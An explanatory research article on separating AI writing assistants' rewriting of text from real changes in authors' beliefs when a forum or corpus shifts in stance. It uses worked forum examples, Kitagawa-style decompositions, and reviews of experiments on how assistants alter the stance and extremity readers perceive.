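# Separating AI rewriting of text from changes in authors' beliefs when the values expressed in a corpus shift

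## What might have changed when the values expressed in a corpus change?

Suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars, and residents discuss the plan on an online forum. In 2024 the posts about the plan oppose it, most of them angrily. In 2025 the average post still opposes it but in milder terms, and many members start writing with ChatGPT or a similar program that year. A councillor who reads the forum to learn what residents think could explain the change in at least two ways. Residents may have become more favorable to the plan, or their views may be the same and the software has made their wording milder.

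The same doubt applies to any body of text, or *corpus*, whose authors have started using an *assistant*, a language model used to draft, complete, edit or rewrite text. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, ran 100 posts from each year through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Pangram flagged none of the posts from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. (A *flagged document* is one that such a detector labels, rightly or wrongly, as written or edited with an assistant.) Because the sample is small, the 2025 figure is compatible with a flagged share of anywhere from about 14% to 30% of the forum's longer posts. For the web as a whole, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one crawlable page in four had AI-generated text in August 2026, after growth of some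 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

### From single posts to a trend

A *corpus trend* is a change in the average of some measure, here stance, from one period to the next. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey, defines stance as the position a text expresses toward a specific target, such as a policy or a person, and distinguishes it from sentiment, the text's general emotional tone. For example, "About time somebody threw those damned cars out" is angry in tone but expresses support for removing the cars. The *expressed stance* of a text is the position it conveys, whoever or whatever worded it, and a *stance score* is a number representing that position.

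Researchers score stance in several ways, the oldest of which is to have people judge the text. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021), two annotators labeled each tweet as for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), about ten readers rated each paragraph on scales from 0 to 100.

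Paying people to rate texts is expensive, so researchers usually score large corpora automatically. Some methods use a word list. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored millions of Reddit comments by how closely their words and phrases resembled those of liberal or conservative speakers in the 2021 Congressional Record. Other methods use a trained classifier, a model that learns from human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. Röttger's team built one whose predictions differed from the readers' average rating by about 6 points out of 100.

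The newest method is to use a language model as a judge. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) the instruction to the judge sets out a scale from 1 to 5, on which a text gets a 1 if it gives only the positive side of an issue, a 2 if it is roughly 90% positive, and a 3 if it is neutral or ambivalent. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) describes a variant with three judge models, from China, the EU and the US, that vote on each text. The average then follows from simple arithmetic:

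$$\text{mean stance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k - 3$$

where $s_k$ is the score of text $k$ and $N$ the number of texts. Subtracting 3 puts neutral at zero. Suppose that on the town forum 1 stands for outright opposition and 5 for outright support. Five posts from 2024 with scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 have a mean stance of −1.6, and five from 2025 with scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of −1.0. The trend is that rise of 0.6.

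### Ways of writing with an assistant

Writers hand over very different amounts of the work to AI. With autocomplete, the writer types and the program suggests the next few words. The assistant in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) was instructed to suggest at most ten words. A writer can also finish a draft and ask the assistant to polish it, or jot down a few points and ask it to expand them. Writers hand over the most when they give only a one-line request, such as "write a post against closing the main street".

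Work on existing text seems to be the most common of these. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing dominates work-related use of the chatbot, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that two-thirds of writing requests are to modify text the user supplied. But David Deming, who co-wrote the first study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that this category includes summaries, critiques, cuts and translations, many of which nobody would publish as their own opinion.

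People use AI differently in other settings. In the first experiment of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests were for editing and 30% for drafting, but 91% of participants asked for at least one complete draft. Many of the students in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) pasted in the essay question before they had written anything. One of them made eleven requests and handed in a 641-word essay, 87% of it written by ChatGPT. A single text can therefore involve several kinds of AI use, and "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a corrected comma to an essay for which the named author supplied only the topic.

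How much the writer provides matters for stance because the assistant has to fill in whatever is missing. A one-line request contains a side but no reasons, concessions or indication of how strongly the writer feels. A full draft contains all of these, and the assistant can only preserve or alter them. In their experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave the assistant either a bare agreement rating, a list of bullet points or the writer's own full paragraph. Readers' impressions changed less when the input was fuller.

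### Expressed stance and belief

*Belief* here means the position an author holds. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they approximate it with a private rating or with what the author writes unaided. An *unassisted outcome* is text, speech or a rating that a person produces without an assistant.

Even text written without AI is an imperfect measure of belief. Joseph and colleagues compared the tweets of 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers from 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey. Timing explains only part of this gap. Some people resisted the vaccine at first and tweeted months later about getting one, but two surveys of the same person agreed far more often than a survey and a tweet separated by the same amount of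 time.

One likely reason is that people adjust what they post to their audience. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 American social media users, who on average agreed that their public posts differ from their private opinions and that they feel pressure to conform. About 29% reported the opposite, amplifying their views. One participant, afraid of accusations of antisemitism, had been posting "more mild versions of my opinion" about Palestine. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge their own conformity, but they suggest that posts can become milder than their writers' opinions without any AI involvement.

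Politeness can do the same on a smaller scale, when a resident softens a complaint because the councillor is a neighbour. Lack of skill can have the opposite effect, because someone who struggles to put a qualified view into words may just write "no". In that case an assistant might bring the text closer to the belief. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, about half of the writers who preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own said they did so because it reflected their opinion better. Their confidence looks misplaced, because readers' impressions matched the writers' self-reports less well with the assistant than without it.

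### Six explanations for a milder forum

The *rewriting effect* is the difference between the text an author publishes with an assistant and the text the same author, with the same belief, would have written without one. Unaided text can already differ from what its author believes, and the definition excludes that difference. Suppose a shopkeeper on the town forum types "this will kill every shop on the street and the council couldn't care less", asks an assistant to polish it, and posts "I am concerned about the effect on local businesses". The text is milder, but her opinion hasn't changed. Rewriting does not always make text milder. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy AI use moved essays toward neutral, while the readers in Röttger's study found assisted writers more extreme.

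Suppose instead that the assistant, while helping her, mentions towns where trade recovered after a closure, and she comes to think the plan might be bearable. The next month she writes a post without the assistant, and it is milder than her old ones. This is a *belief effect*, a change in what an author would write unaided, caused by a change in their beliefs. It can occur alongside rewriting. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants shifted both the opinions in people's texts and the attitudes those people held afterwards.

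The forum's average can also move without any member changing. If the three angriest residents leave, the remaining posts are milder on average. The average also becomes milder if an assistant makes posting easy enough to draw in people who never bothered before, and those people care less about the street. This is a *composition effect*, a change in the corpus average that comes from who writes and how much.

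Changes in who participates can have large effects. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion Reddit comments and found that the site's sharp polarization around the 2016 US election came disproportionately from new and newly political users, while individual users rarely polarized. They measured polarization by the communities in which people commented, not by the wording of the comments. *Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter* attributes a substantial part of the rise in polarization between the 2016 and 2020 elections to users arriving and leaving, although users present at both elections had also grown more polarized. To distinguish changes in who participates from changes in individual users, a researcher needs an *author panel*, a dataset that follows the same authors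 across several periods.

*Spillover* is a change in people's unaided writing caused by reading other people's AI-assisted text, so it can affect people who have never used an assistant. After a year of reading measured, balanced posts, a resident who writes everything himself may start his own with "I can see both sides", perhaps because he now sees both sides, or perhaps because other people on the forum write that way. In the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, hostility fell after ChatGPT's release even among comments that the researchers classed as human-written. Spillover could explain this, but so could undetected AI use.

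Evidence from speech is easier to trust on that point, since a person speaking spontaneously has no AI assistant. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) documents a rise in unscripted podcast conversation of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. However, the speakers could have picked up these words from their own chats with ChatGPT rather than from other people's text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in unscripted speech, but notes that many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022. Adopting new words also doesn't show that a speaker's opinions have changed.

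An outside event may have caused the change. If the town council adds loading bays and free parking to the plan in early 2025, opposition will soften, and the timing will make AI assistants look like the cause. Outside events usually work by changing people's beliefs, so an event and a change in belief can both be part of the explanation. But if the event accounts for the whole change, the assistant was not the cause. A slow trend that was already under way can also be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that the recent move toward longer words and harder prose began before any of the papers' writers could have used a language model.

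Lastly, the stance score may change with style. A word list that counts "disgrace" and "idiots" as signs of opposition will score a polished post as near neutral even if every resident would read it as firm opposition. When a language model is the judge, *Templated or fully synthetic?* warns that its political leanings can't be separated from its labels, and *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that if its verdict changes when the researcher rewords the question, it is partly measuring the wording. Changing the judge or its instruction between two years of data could therefore produce a trend by itself.

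Writing style may also affect how extreme an author seems to human readers. In Röttger's data, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Readers may mistake clear prose for strong views, or people with strong views may just write more confidently. Either way, a scoring error is hard to distinguish from a rewriting effect when the readers are human. If confident wording leads most people to see a more extreme author, the text does convey a more extreme stance, even if every claim in it is unchanged.

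### Why the answer matters

If the councillor is seeing a rewriting effect, the residents are as angry as ever and the forum has become a bad guide to their opinions. She may find this out at the public meeting. If she is seeing a belief effect, the residents' opinions have changed and the milder posts are accurate. Developers could try to address a rewriting effect by making an assistant keep closer to the writer's own position. This would do little about a belief effect, where the question is whether the assistant persuaded people fairly, or whether it persuaded them at all.

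Other residents read the same mild posts in both cases. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers more than the writers' own paragraphs did, and that this advantage was concentrated where the assistant had most changed how the writer came across. So the shopkeeper's polished post could shift her neighbours' views even though it misstates her own, and AI rewriting in one year could change readers' beliefs in the next.

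## Why can the corpus average not tell the explanations apart?

A councillor who has only the forum's yearly average is trying to work out several unknown quantities from one number. If we write the explanations as terms in a sum, we can see exactly why this is difficult and which measurement would resolve it.

In the examples below, suppose readers score each post about the street closure from 0 (complete support) to 100 (complete opposition), with 50 as neutral. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the five-point scale used earlier, so the average falls when a forum becomes milder.

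### One author

Let $Y(a,b)$ be the score of a post by an author with belief $b$, where $a=1$ if she writes with an assistant and $a=0$ if not. Her belief is $b_0$ in 2024 and $b_1$ in 2025.

The shopkeeper wrote her 2024 post unaided and readers gave it 70, so $Y(0,b_0)=70$. She wrote her 2025 post with an assistant and readers gave it 58, so $Y(1,b_1)=58$. Suppose that without the assistant her 2025 post would have scored 66. The fall of 12 points then splits as follows:

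$$Y(1,b_1)-Y(0,b_0)=\underbrace{[Y(1,b_1)-Y(0,b_1)]}_{\text{rewriting effect: }58-66=-8}+\underbrace{[Y(0,b_1)-Y(0,b_0)]}_{\text{belief effect: }66-70=-4}$$

The equation is true for any value of $Y(0,b_1)$, because it only subtracts that term and adds it back. If her unaided post would have scored 60, the rewriting effect is −2 and the belief effect is −10. Her two published posts fit both splits.

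The notation also assumes that the same belief, written without AI help, would get the same score in either year. Spillover or a change of judge model can break this assumption, and the "belief effect" would then include something other than belief. The examples here leave out these complications.

### From one author to the forum

The forum's average also depends on who posts. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method for separating changes in a population's make-up from changes within its groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age distributions. A town full of pensioners can have a high death rate even if its residents are healthy for their age.

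Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the posts and $m_g$ the group's average score, with 0 and 1 marking the two years. Kitagawa's formula is

$$\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0=\underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g1}-w_{g0})\,\frac{m_{g0}+m_{g1}}{2}}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g (m_{g1}-m_{g0})\,\frac{w_{g0}+w_{g1}}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Kitagawa worked with rates, but Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a related formula for changes in population averages generally in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. They apply it to the average age at childbearing in China, Denmark and Mexico. Kitagawa's version requires only each group's share and average, so the forum's operator could supply the figures without identifying anyone.

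Suppose shopkeepers write half the posts in 2024, with an average of 70, and other residents write the other half, with an average of 50, so the forum's average is 60. In 2025 shopkeepers write 40% of the posts and average 66, while other residents write 60% and average 51, so the forum's average falls to 57. The between-group term is −0.1 × 68 + 0.1 × 50.5 = −1.75, and the within-group term is −4 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.55 = −1.25. More than half of the 3-point fall comes from shopkeepers writing a smaller share of the posts.

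Turnover of this kind can matter a great deal in writing. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. It found that 54.7% of the variance explained by time was better explained by an author's year of birth than by a book's year of publication. Authors changed their writing over their careers, but much more slowly as they got older.

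A group's average can change even when none of its members do, because people join and leave. *Fragmentation of a longitudinal population-scale social network* (2026), which applies a similar formula to demographic groups in the Netherlands, labels the within-group part "within-individual changes". That label is reliable only if the groups keep the same members. Treating each author as a group of one avoids this problem. The between-group term is then the composition effect, and the within-group term combines the changes in individual authors, each of which is a rewriting effect plus a belief effect.

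Kitagawa's formula does not separate AI rewriting from changes in belief. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, for example, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to score 9.4 million American job postings by how much of the work generative AI could speed up. The average score was below its 2021 level from the third quarter of 2023 onward. They attribute 52% of that decline to a different mix of jobs, 39.5% to changed postings for comparable jobs, and the rest to the two together. They interpret the changed postings as firms redesigning the work. But if employers had also started writing their advertisements with ChatGPT, the listed tasks could change while the job stayed the same, and the formula would give the same 39.5%.

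### Three forums with the same average

Now suppose that the forum has 100 posts in each year, one per author, and that everyone writes unaided in 2024, when the average is 60. In 2025, authors use an assistant for 40 of the posts, which average 52.5. The other 60 posts still average 60. The 2025 average is

$$0.4\times 52.5+0.6\times 60=57$$

In case A, the same 100 residents post in both years and nobody changes their mind. Forty of them start using an assistant that lowers the score of each of their posts by 7.5 points. Without the assistant, their posts would have averaged 60 again.

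In case B, the same residents post in both years, but the 40 who use an assistant have come to oppose the plan less. The assistant is faithful, meaning it corrects their grammar without changing the position they express. Their posts average 52.5, as they would have without the assistant.

In case C, 40 residents who averaged 60 stop posting, and 40 newcomers take their place. The newcomers have always held opinions at 52.5, and they use a faithful assistant. No one has changed their opinion, and all the texts express their writers' opinions accurately. Polarization on Reddit is a real example of this type of change, although it went toward the extremes. Waller and Anderson traced it largely to new and newly political users.

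The causes can also combine. For example, the 40 users' beliefs might have moved by −3 while the assistant's rewriting subtracts another 4.5. Since users write 40% of the posts, belief contributes 0.4 × −3 = −1.2 to the forum's change and rewriting contributes 0.4 × −4.5 = −1.8.

| Case | Users' 2025 average if they had written unaided | Rewriting contribution | Belief contribution | Composition contribution | Forum average in 2025 |
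|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| B | 52.5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 57 |
| C | 52.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 57 |
| Mixed | 57 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 57 |

Any pair of effects that adds up to −7.5 among the users fits the average equally well, even if the effects have opposite signs. If the users' beliefs had hardened by 7.5 points while the assistant softened their posts by 15, the posts would still average 52.5. The councillor would see a milder forum even though the town had become more hostile to her plan.

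Even the full list of scores and a perfect detector of AI use could not separate all three cases, because each case can produce the same 100 scores, with the assistant used for the same 40 posts. The authors' names would reveal the newcomers in case C but would not distinguish A from B.

Even finding that all the assistant's users are newcomers would not establish case C. The newcomers might share the old residents' views and average 60 when writing unaided, while the assistant lowers their posts to 52.5. Rewriting would then have caused the fall, even though every assisted post came from a new account. Kitagawa's formula can't be applied here because it requires a 2024 average for each group, and newcomers don't have one.

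Researchers often deal with this by comparing only the groups present in both periods. In the job-posting study, Wang and colleagues dropped types of job that appeared in only one period and rescaled the shares of the rest. This made almost no difference, altering the measured changes by at most 0.0005 when the largest were about 0.02. On the forum in case C, the same procedure would leave 60 residents who average 60 in both years, so the whole fall would come from the discarded posts.

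### When one effect depends on the other

So far the assistant has subtracted a fixed number of points. Real assistants may not work that way. Suppose that an assistant halves the distance between a post and the neutral point of 50, and that a resident's unaided score goes from 70 to 60 because her view has softened. The four possible posts would score

$$Y(0,b_0)=70,\quad Y(0,b_1)=60,\quad Y(1,b_0)=60,\quad Y(1,b_1)=55$$

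Her published score falls from 70 to 55. If the calculation changes her belief first and then adds the assistant, the score falls from 70 to 60 and then to 55, so belief accounts for −10 and rewriting for −5. If it adds the assistant first, the score falls by the same steps, but rewriting accounts for −10 and belief for −5. The resident, the assistant and the posts are the same in both calculations.

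The gap between them is the *interaction*, the amount by which one effect changes when the other is present. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it, which in the notation used here is

$$Y(1,b_1)-Y(0,b_1)-Y(1,b_0)+Y(0,b_0)=55-60-60+70=5$$

When this is zero, as it is for an assistant that always subtracts 7.5, both orders give the same split. Medical statisticians know the problem well. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) discuss how to divide the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure between body weight and other pathways. With one intermediate cause, there are two valid ways to divide the total, and they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. The number of valid ways rises to 24 when there are two intermediate causes and one can affect the other.

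Some evidence suggests that language models treat different starting positions differently. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave models a position on each of 112 debate topics and had them write an argument for it. A second call to the same model judged which of five positions the argument expressed. With GPT-5.4, the judged position matched the assigned one 98% of the time for "disagree strongly", but only 14% of the time for "disagree". On a proposal to raise fuel tax, arguments for moderate positions tended to be judged as expressing extreme ones.

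With an assistant like that, a resident who had moved from strong to moderate opposition might publish much the same post as before. The belief effect and the rewriting effect would nearly cancel, so her scores would barely change. But the models in this experiment were given only a position to write from, not a person's draft. They also did the judging, so some of the measured shift may come from misreading. A small comparison with human readers on one topic suggested that both the models' writing and their reading contributed to the shift.

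Composition effects also depend on order. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that decompositions like Kitagawa's can give different answers depending on which group serves as the reference. In the shopkeeper example, valuing the new mix of authors at their 2024 scores gives a composition effect of −2 and a within-group effect of −1. Using their 2025 scores gives −1.5 for each. Kitagawa's figures, −1.75 and −1.25, are the averages of these results.

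Researchers disagree about how to treat the interaction. In the halving example, averaging the two orders gives −7.5 each for belief and rewriting. Wang and colleagues report the interaction separately, which would give −10 for belief, −10 for rewriting and +5 for the interaction. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual on these methods, leaves interactions out to make the results easier to interpret.

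That simplicity is a drawback when most of the effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so neither has a separate effect that could be reported as its share.

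Something similar could happen on the forum. A resident who has come to doubt his opposition, but cannot put his doubts into words, may keep writing "no" and scoring 70. If he still held his old, simple view, his post would score 70 even with an assistant. His post scores 60 only when he has both the doubts and the assistant.

### The convention, and the post nobody wrote

From here on, the calculation changes who writes first, then what they believe, and adds the assistant last. If everyone wrote unaided in the earlier period, the change in the corpus average is

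$$\begin{aligned}\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0={}&\underbrace{\sum_i (w_{i1}-w_{i0})\,Y_i(0,b_0)}_{\text{composition effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_{i1}\,[Y_i(0,b_1)-Y_i(0,b_0)]}_{\text{belief effect}}\\&+\underbrace{\sum_i w_{i1}\,[Y_i(a_i,b_1)-Y_i(0,b_1)]}_{\text{rewriting effect}}\end{aligned}$$

where $w_i$ is author $i$'s share of the posts in each year and $a_i$ is 1 if the author used an assistant in the later one. For a newcomer, $Y_i(0,b_0)$ is the score of the post that person would have written in 2024. The formula reproduces the contributions in the table, and in the halving example it assigns −10 to belief and −5 to rewriting.

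This order fits the councillor's question of how much changes in residents' beliefs would have changed their unaided posts. The opposite order would need $Y(1,b_0)$, the post that an author with last year's opinion would have published with this year's assistant. A researcher could approximate it by pasting a 2024 post into the assistant, but would not learn which suggestions the author would have accepted.

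Under this convention, the resident with doubts has a belief effect of zero, because his unaided post would still have said "no". All 10 points count as rewriting, even though the assistant brought his text closer to his opinion. A large rewriting effect therefore does not always mean that the assistant distorted the author's opinion.

The order of the calculation also does not show the order of events. *Decomposing mental health inequities* distinguishes mediation analysis, which assumes one variable lies on the causal path to another, from Kitagawa's family of methods, which does not. The belief effect here covers a change of mind from any source, including the free parking, a neighbour or the assistant itself.

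Both the belief effect and the rewriting effect contain $Y(0,b_1)$, the score of what the author would write now without help. Researchers can come close to observing it in an experiment, as Röttger's team did by having 2,939 writers produce political paragraphs both with and without an assistant. On a real forum, the shopkeeper publishes only one version of each post. Her 2024 post gives $Y(0,b_0)$ and her 2025 post gives $Y(1,b_1)$, but $Y(0,b_1)$ is missing because she didn't write an unaided version in 2025.

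Any study of a real corpus therefore has to estimate that score, and an error in the estimate shifts points from one effect to the other. If a researcher puts the 40 users' unaided average 2 points too high, the rewriting effect looks 0.8 points larger across the forum and the belief effect 0.8 points smaller. The two still add up to −3, so the total can't be used to detect the error. The convenient substitutes for the missing score are the average for the users' own posts from 2024 and the average for the 2025 posts of residents who write unaided. Both are 60 in cases A and B, so using either would give the answer of case A even if case B were true.

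## How much does an assistant change the stance a text expresses?

When people in an experiment write on the same subject with and without an assistant, their beliefs have little time to change in between. The difference between the stance scores of the two texts is therefore almost entirely due to the assistant's rewriting.

### The same writers with and without an assistant

Röttger and colleagues gave 1,501 British adults three political propositions each, such as one on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. The writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A mid-2025 version of Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek generated another paragraph from one of these three inputs. The writers edited it until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone. Afterwards,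 10,017 readers who did not know AI was involved judged the paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its writer.

With the assistant, writers seemed 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (2026), gives these figures as 4.3, 7.4 and 3.2. It also reports that writers seemed 9.5 points more optimistic and their paragraphs 22.7 points more informative.

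A post can therefore look calmer and more extreme at the same time. On the town forum, a councillor who looks for anger would think residents had become less angry, while one who looks for firm positions would think their views had become firmer.

Extremity is distance from neutral, so a change in extremity doesn't determine which way the forum's average will move. Suppose 75 opponents of the street closure write posts that score 70 and 25 supporters write posts that score 30, for an average of 60. If an assistant pushes every post 4 points further from neutral, the scores become 74 and 26, and the average rises to 62. If the forum had 50 people on each side, the average would stay at 50 while the two sides' scores moved further apart.

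The assistant also made writers look more alike. Readers' ratings of confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 for the writers' own paragraphs and 20.5 for the assisted ones. Writers also seemed better educated with the assistant, which made the odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket 5.3 times as large. A researcher who infers authors' backgrounds from their prose could mistake this for a composition effect and conclude that better-educated residents had joined the forum.

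Readers' impressions changed much less when the writer gave the assistant more to work from. Averaged over the 20 questions with a scale from 0 to 100, they moved by 10.5 points when the assistant had only the writer's agreement rating, and by 4.8 when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it. The earlier version of the paper, which also reports the conditions in between, gives 10.2 for a rating, 9.8 for bullet points, 5.9 for a request to "improve" the paragraph and 4.5 for a request to "rewrite" it. If most people use assistants to work on existing text, the lower figures are probably closer to everyday use. But these averages combine impressions ranging from clarity to disgust, and the effect on extremity alone was largest with bullet points.

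Writers edited 23% of the assistant's paragraphs, most of them lightly, and preferred the assistant's version to their own in 63% of cases. The main analysis leaves out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, because they would probably not have published the assistant's. Including those cases gives similar results. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when their reputation depends on the text.

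### Warnings, instructions and reranking

The writers did not want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of that outcome at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. Yet they accepted paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, perhaps because they didn't know this could happen.

A second study tested that explanation on 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up warning before they edited the assistant's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they tend to like, such as seeming clearer, or both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the assistant's version 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings changed either rate significantly.

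Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems a little strong, because a writer who has been warned that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme can't tell from the warning whether it has done so in her own paragraph, and she can't see how ten strangers would interpret it.

The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to fix the assistant instead. It used only bullet points as input, and without any intervention the assistant made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the prompt included an extra 113 words describing the problem and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance, the increase was 6.2 points. The difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

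*Reranking* worked better. The assistant generated ten candidate paragraphs, and a program picked the one that it predicted would distort the writer's stance least. The program relied on two models trained on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted the stance $s_k$ that readers would see in candidate $k$. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance $t$ that they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The candidate's excess extremity is then

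$$\delta_k = |s_k-50|-|t-50|$$

and the program chose the candidate with the smallest $w\,|\delta_k|$, where the weight $w$ is 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme than the writer's paragraph and 0.448 if it is not. The weights are the shares of writers who objected to a change in each direction. Suppose the program expects readers to place the writer's own paragraph at 30. A candidate at 26 is 4 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 2.75, while one at 35 is 5 points too mild and gets a penalty of 2.24. The program picks the milder paragraph even though it is slightly further from the target.

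Reranking cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, a reduction of about 55%. A better target might have reduced it further, because the model that predicted readers' impressions from bullet points was off by an average of 9.3 points, more than the distortion it was supposed to help remove. But writers preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity, which writers wanted to keep.

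### Is the assistant's text closer to the belief?

When writers preferred the assistant's paragraph, they said in 52.1% of cases that it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written. These were about a third of all cases in the main study. If the writers were right, some of the added extremity may correct an understatement in their own writing. Suppose a resident would put her opposition to a street closure at 85. Readers place her own post at 70, because she explains herself poorly, and the assisted version at 78. The rewriting effect is 8 points, and it brings the text closer to what she believes.

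The experiment collected the data needed to check this. Each writer privately rated their agreement, so a researcher could measure how far readers' impressions of the writer's stance were from that rating, for both the unaided and the assisted paragraph. The assistant did make readers' perceptions less accurate when compared with writers' self-reports, but that comparison may not have covered stance. The methods section gives the writer's confidence as its only example of a question and does not say whether stance was included. The result is a reason to doubt the writers' claim, but readers could misjudge how sure a writer is and still be right about which side the writer is on, and how strongly.

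The writers' explanation is also open to doubt because they gave it just after reading a fluent paragraph arguing their side, and it is easy to agree with a well-written argument for one's own view. But the agreement rating is an imperfect standard too. Two people with the same opinion may choose ratings of 70 and 85, and readers may use the scale differently from writers.

Reranking doesn't show whether the assistant distorted writers' views or corrected how they had expressed them, because it aimed to match the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph, not the writer's private rating. It would therefore undo corrections as well as distortions. Some of the writers who liked the reranked paragraphs less may have lost a better statement of their view.

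### Essays that turn out neutral

The trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a GPT-4o-mini chat window, which they could use however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of these 55 as light users because they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and the other 27 as heavy users. They checked these reports against the chat records. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

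The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 34% or from 40% to 68%. In groups this small, only a gap about as large as the second would be statistically significant. The paper gives two p-values for the result, 0.017 in a figure caption and "p < 0.036" in the text. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one in the caption matches the test statistic printed beside it. An abstract of an earlier version with 50 users, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, does not mention neutrality.

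A bigger problem is that the participants sorted themselves into heavy and light users after the random assignment. Suppose half of all people have no firm view about money and happiness and write neutral essays 60% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. The group without an assistant would then produce 40% neutral essays. If the undecided people in the group with an assistant became the heavy users, 60% of the heavy users' essays would be neutral. That share would be 50% higher than in the group without an assistant, even if the assistant had no effect on anyone's stance.

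The team chose the grouping before analysing the results, which stops anyone from picking a cutoff to suit the finding, but grouping people by how much they used the assistant still breaks the randomisation. Comparing all 55 people who had the assistant with all 45 who did not would preserve it. In the example, both groups would come out at 40%. The paper's significance test compares only the heavy users with the group that wrote alone.

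The paper infers from this result that the generated essays fail to convey users' actual opinions. The trial can't show this, because its questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and writing but didn't have participants rate their position on the essay question. Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. A person can agree with an essay's conclusion even if she thinks the essay doesn't sound like her.

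### Extreme in one experiment, neutral in the other

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Röttger and colleagues | *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give an opinion on a political proposition | Answer an open question about money and happiness |
| Input to the assistant | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the participant typed |
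| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Stance score | About ten readers per text, from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o, with three categories |
| Comparison | The same writers with and without the assistant | Heavy users and people without an assistant |

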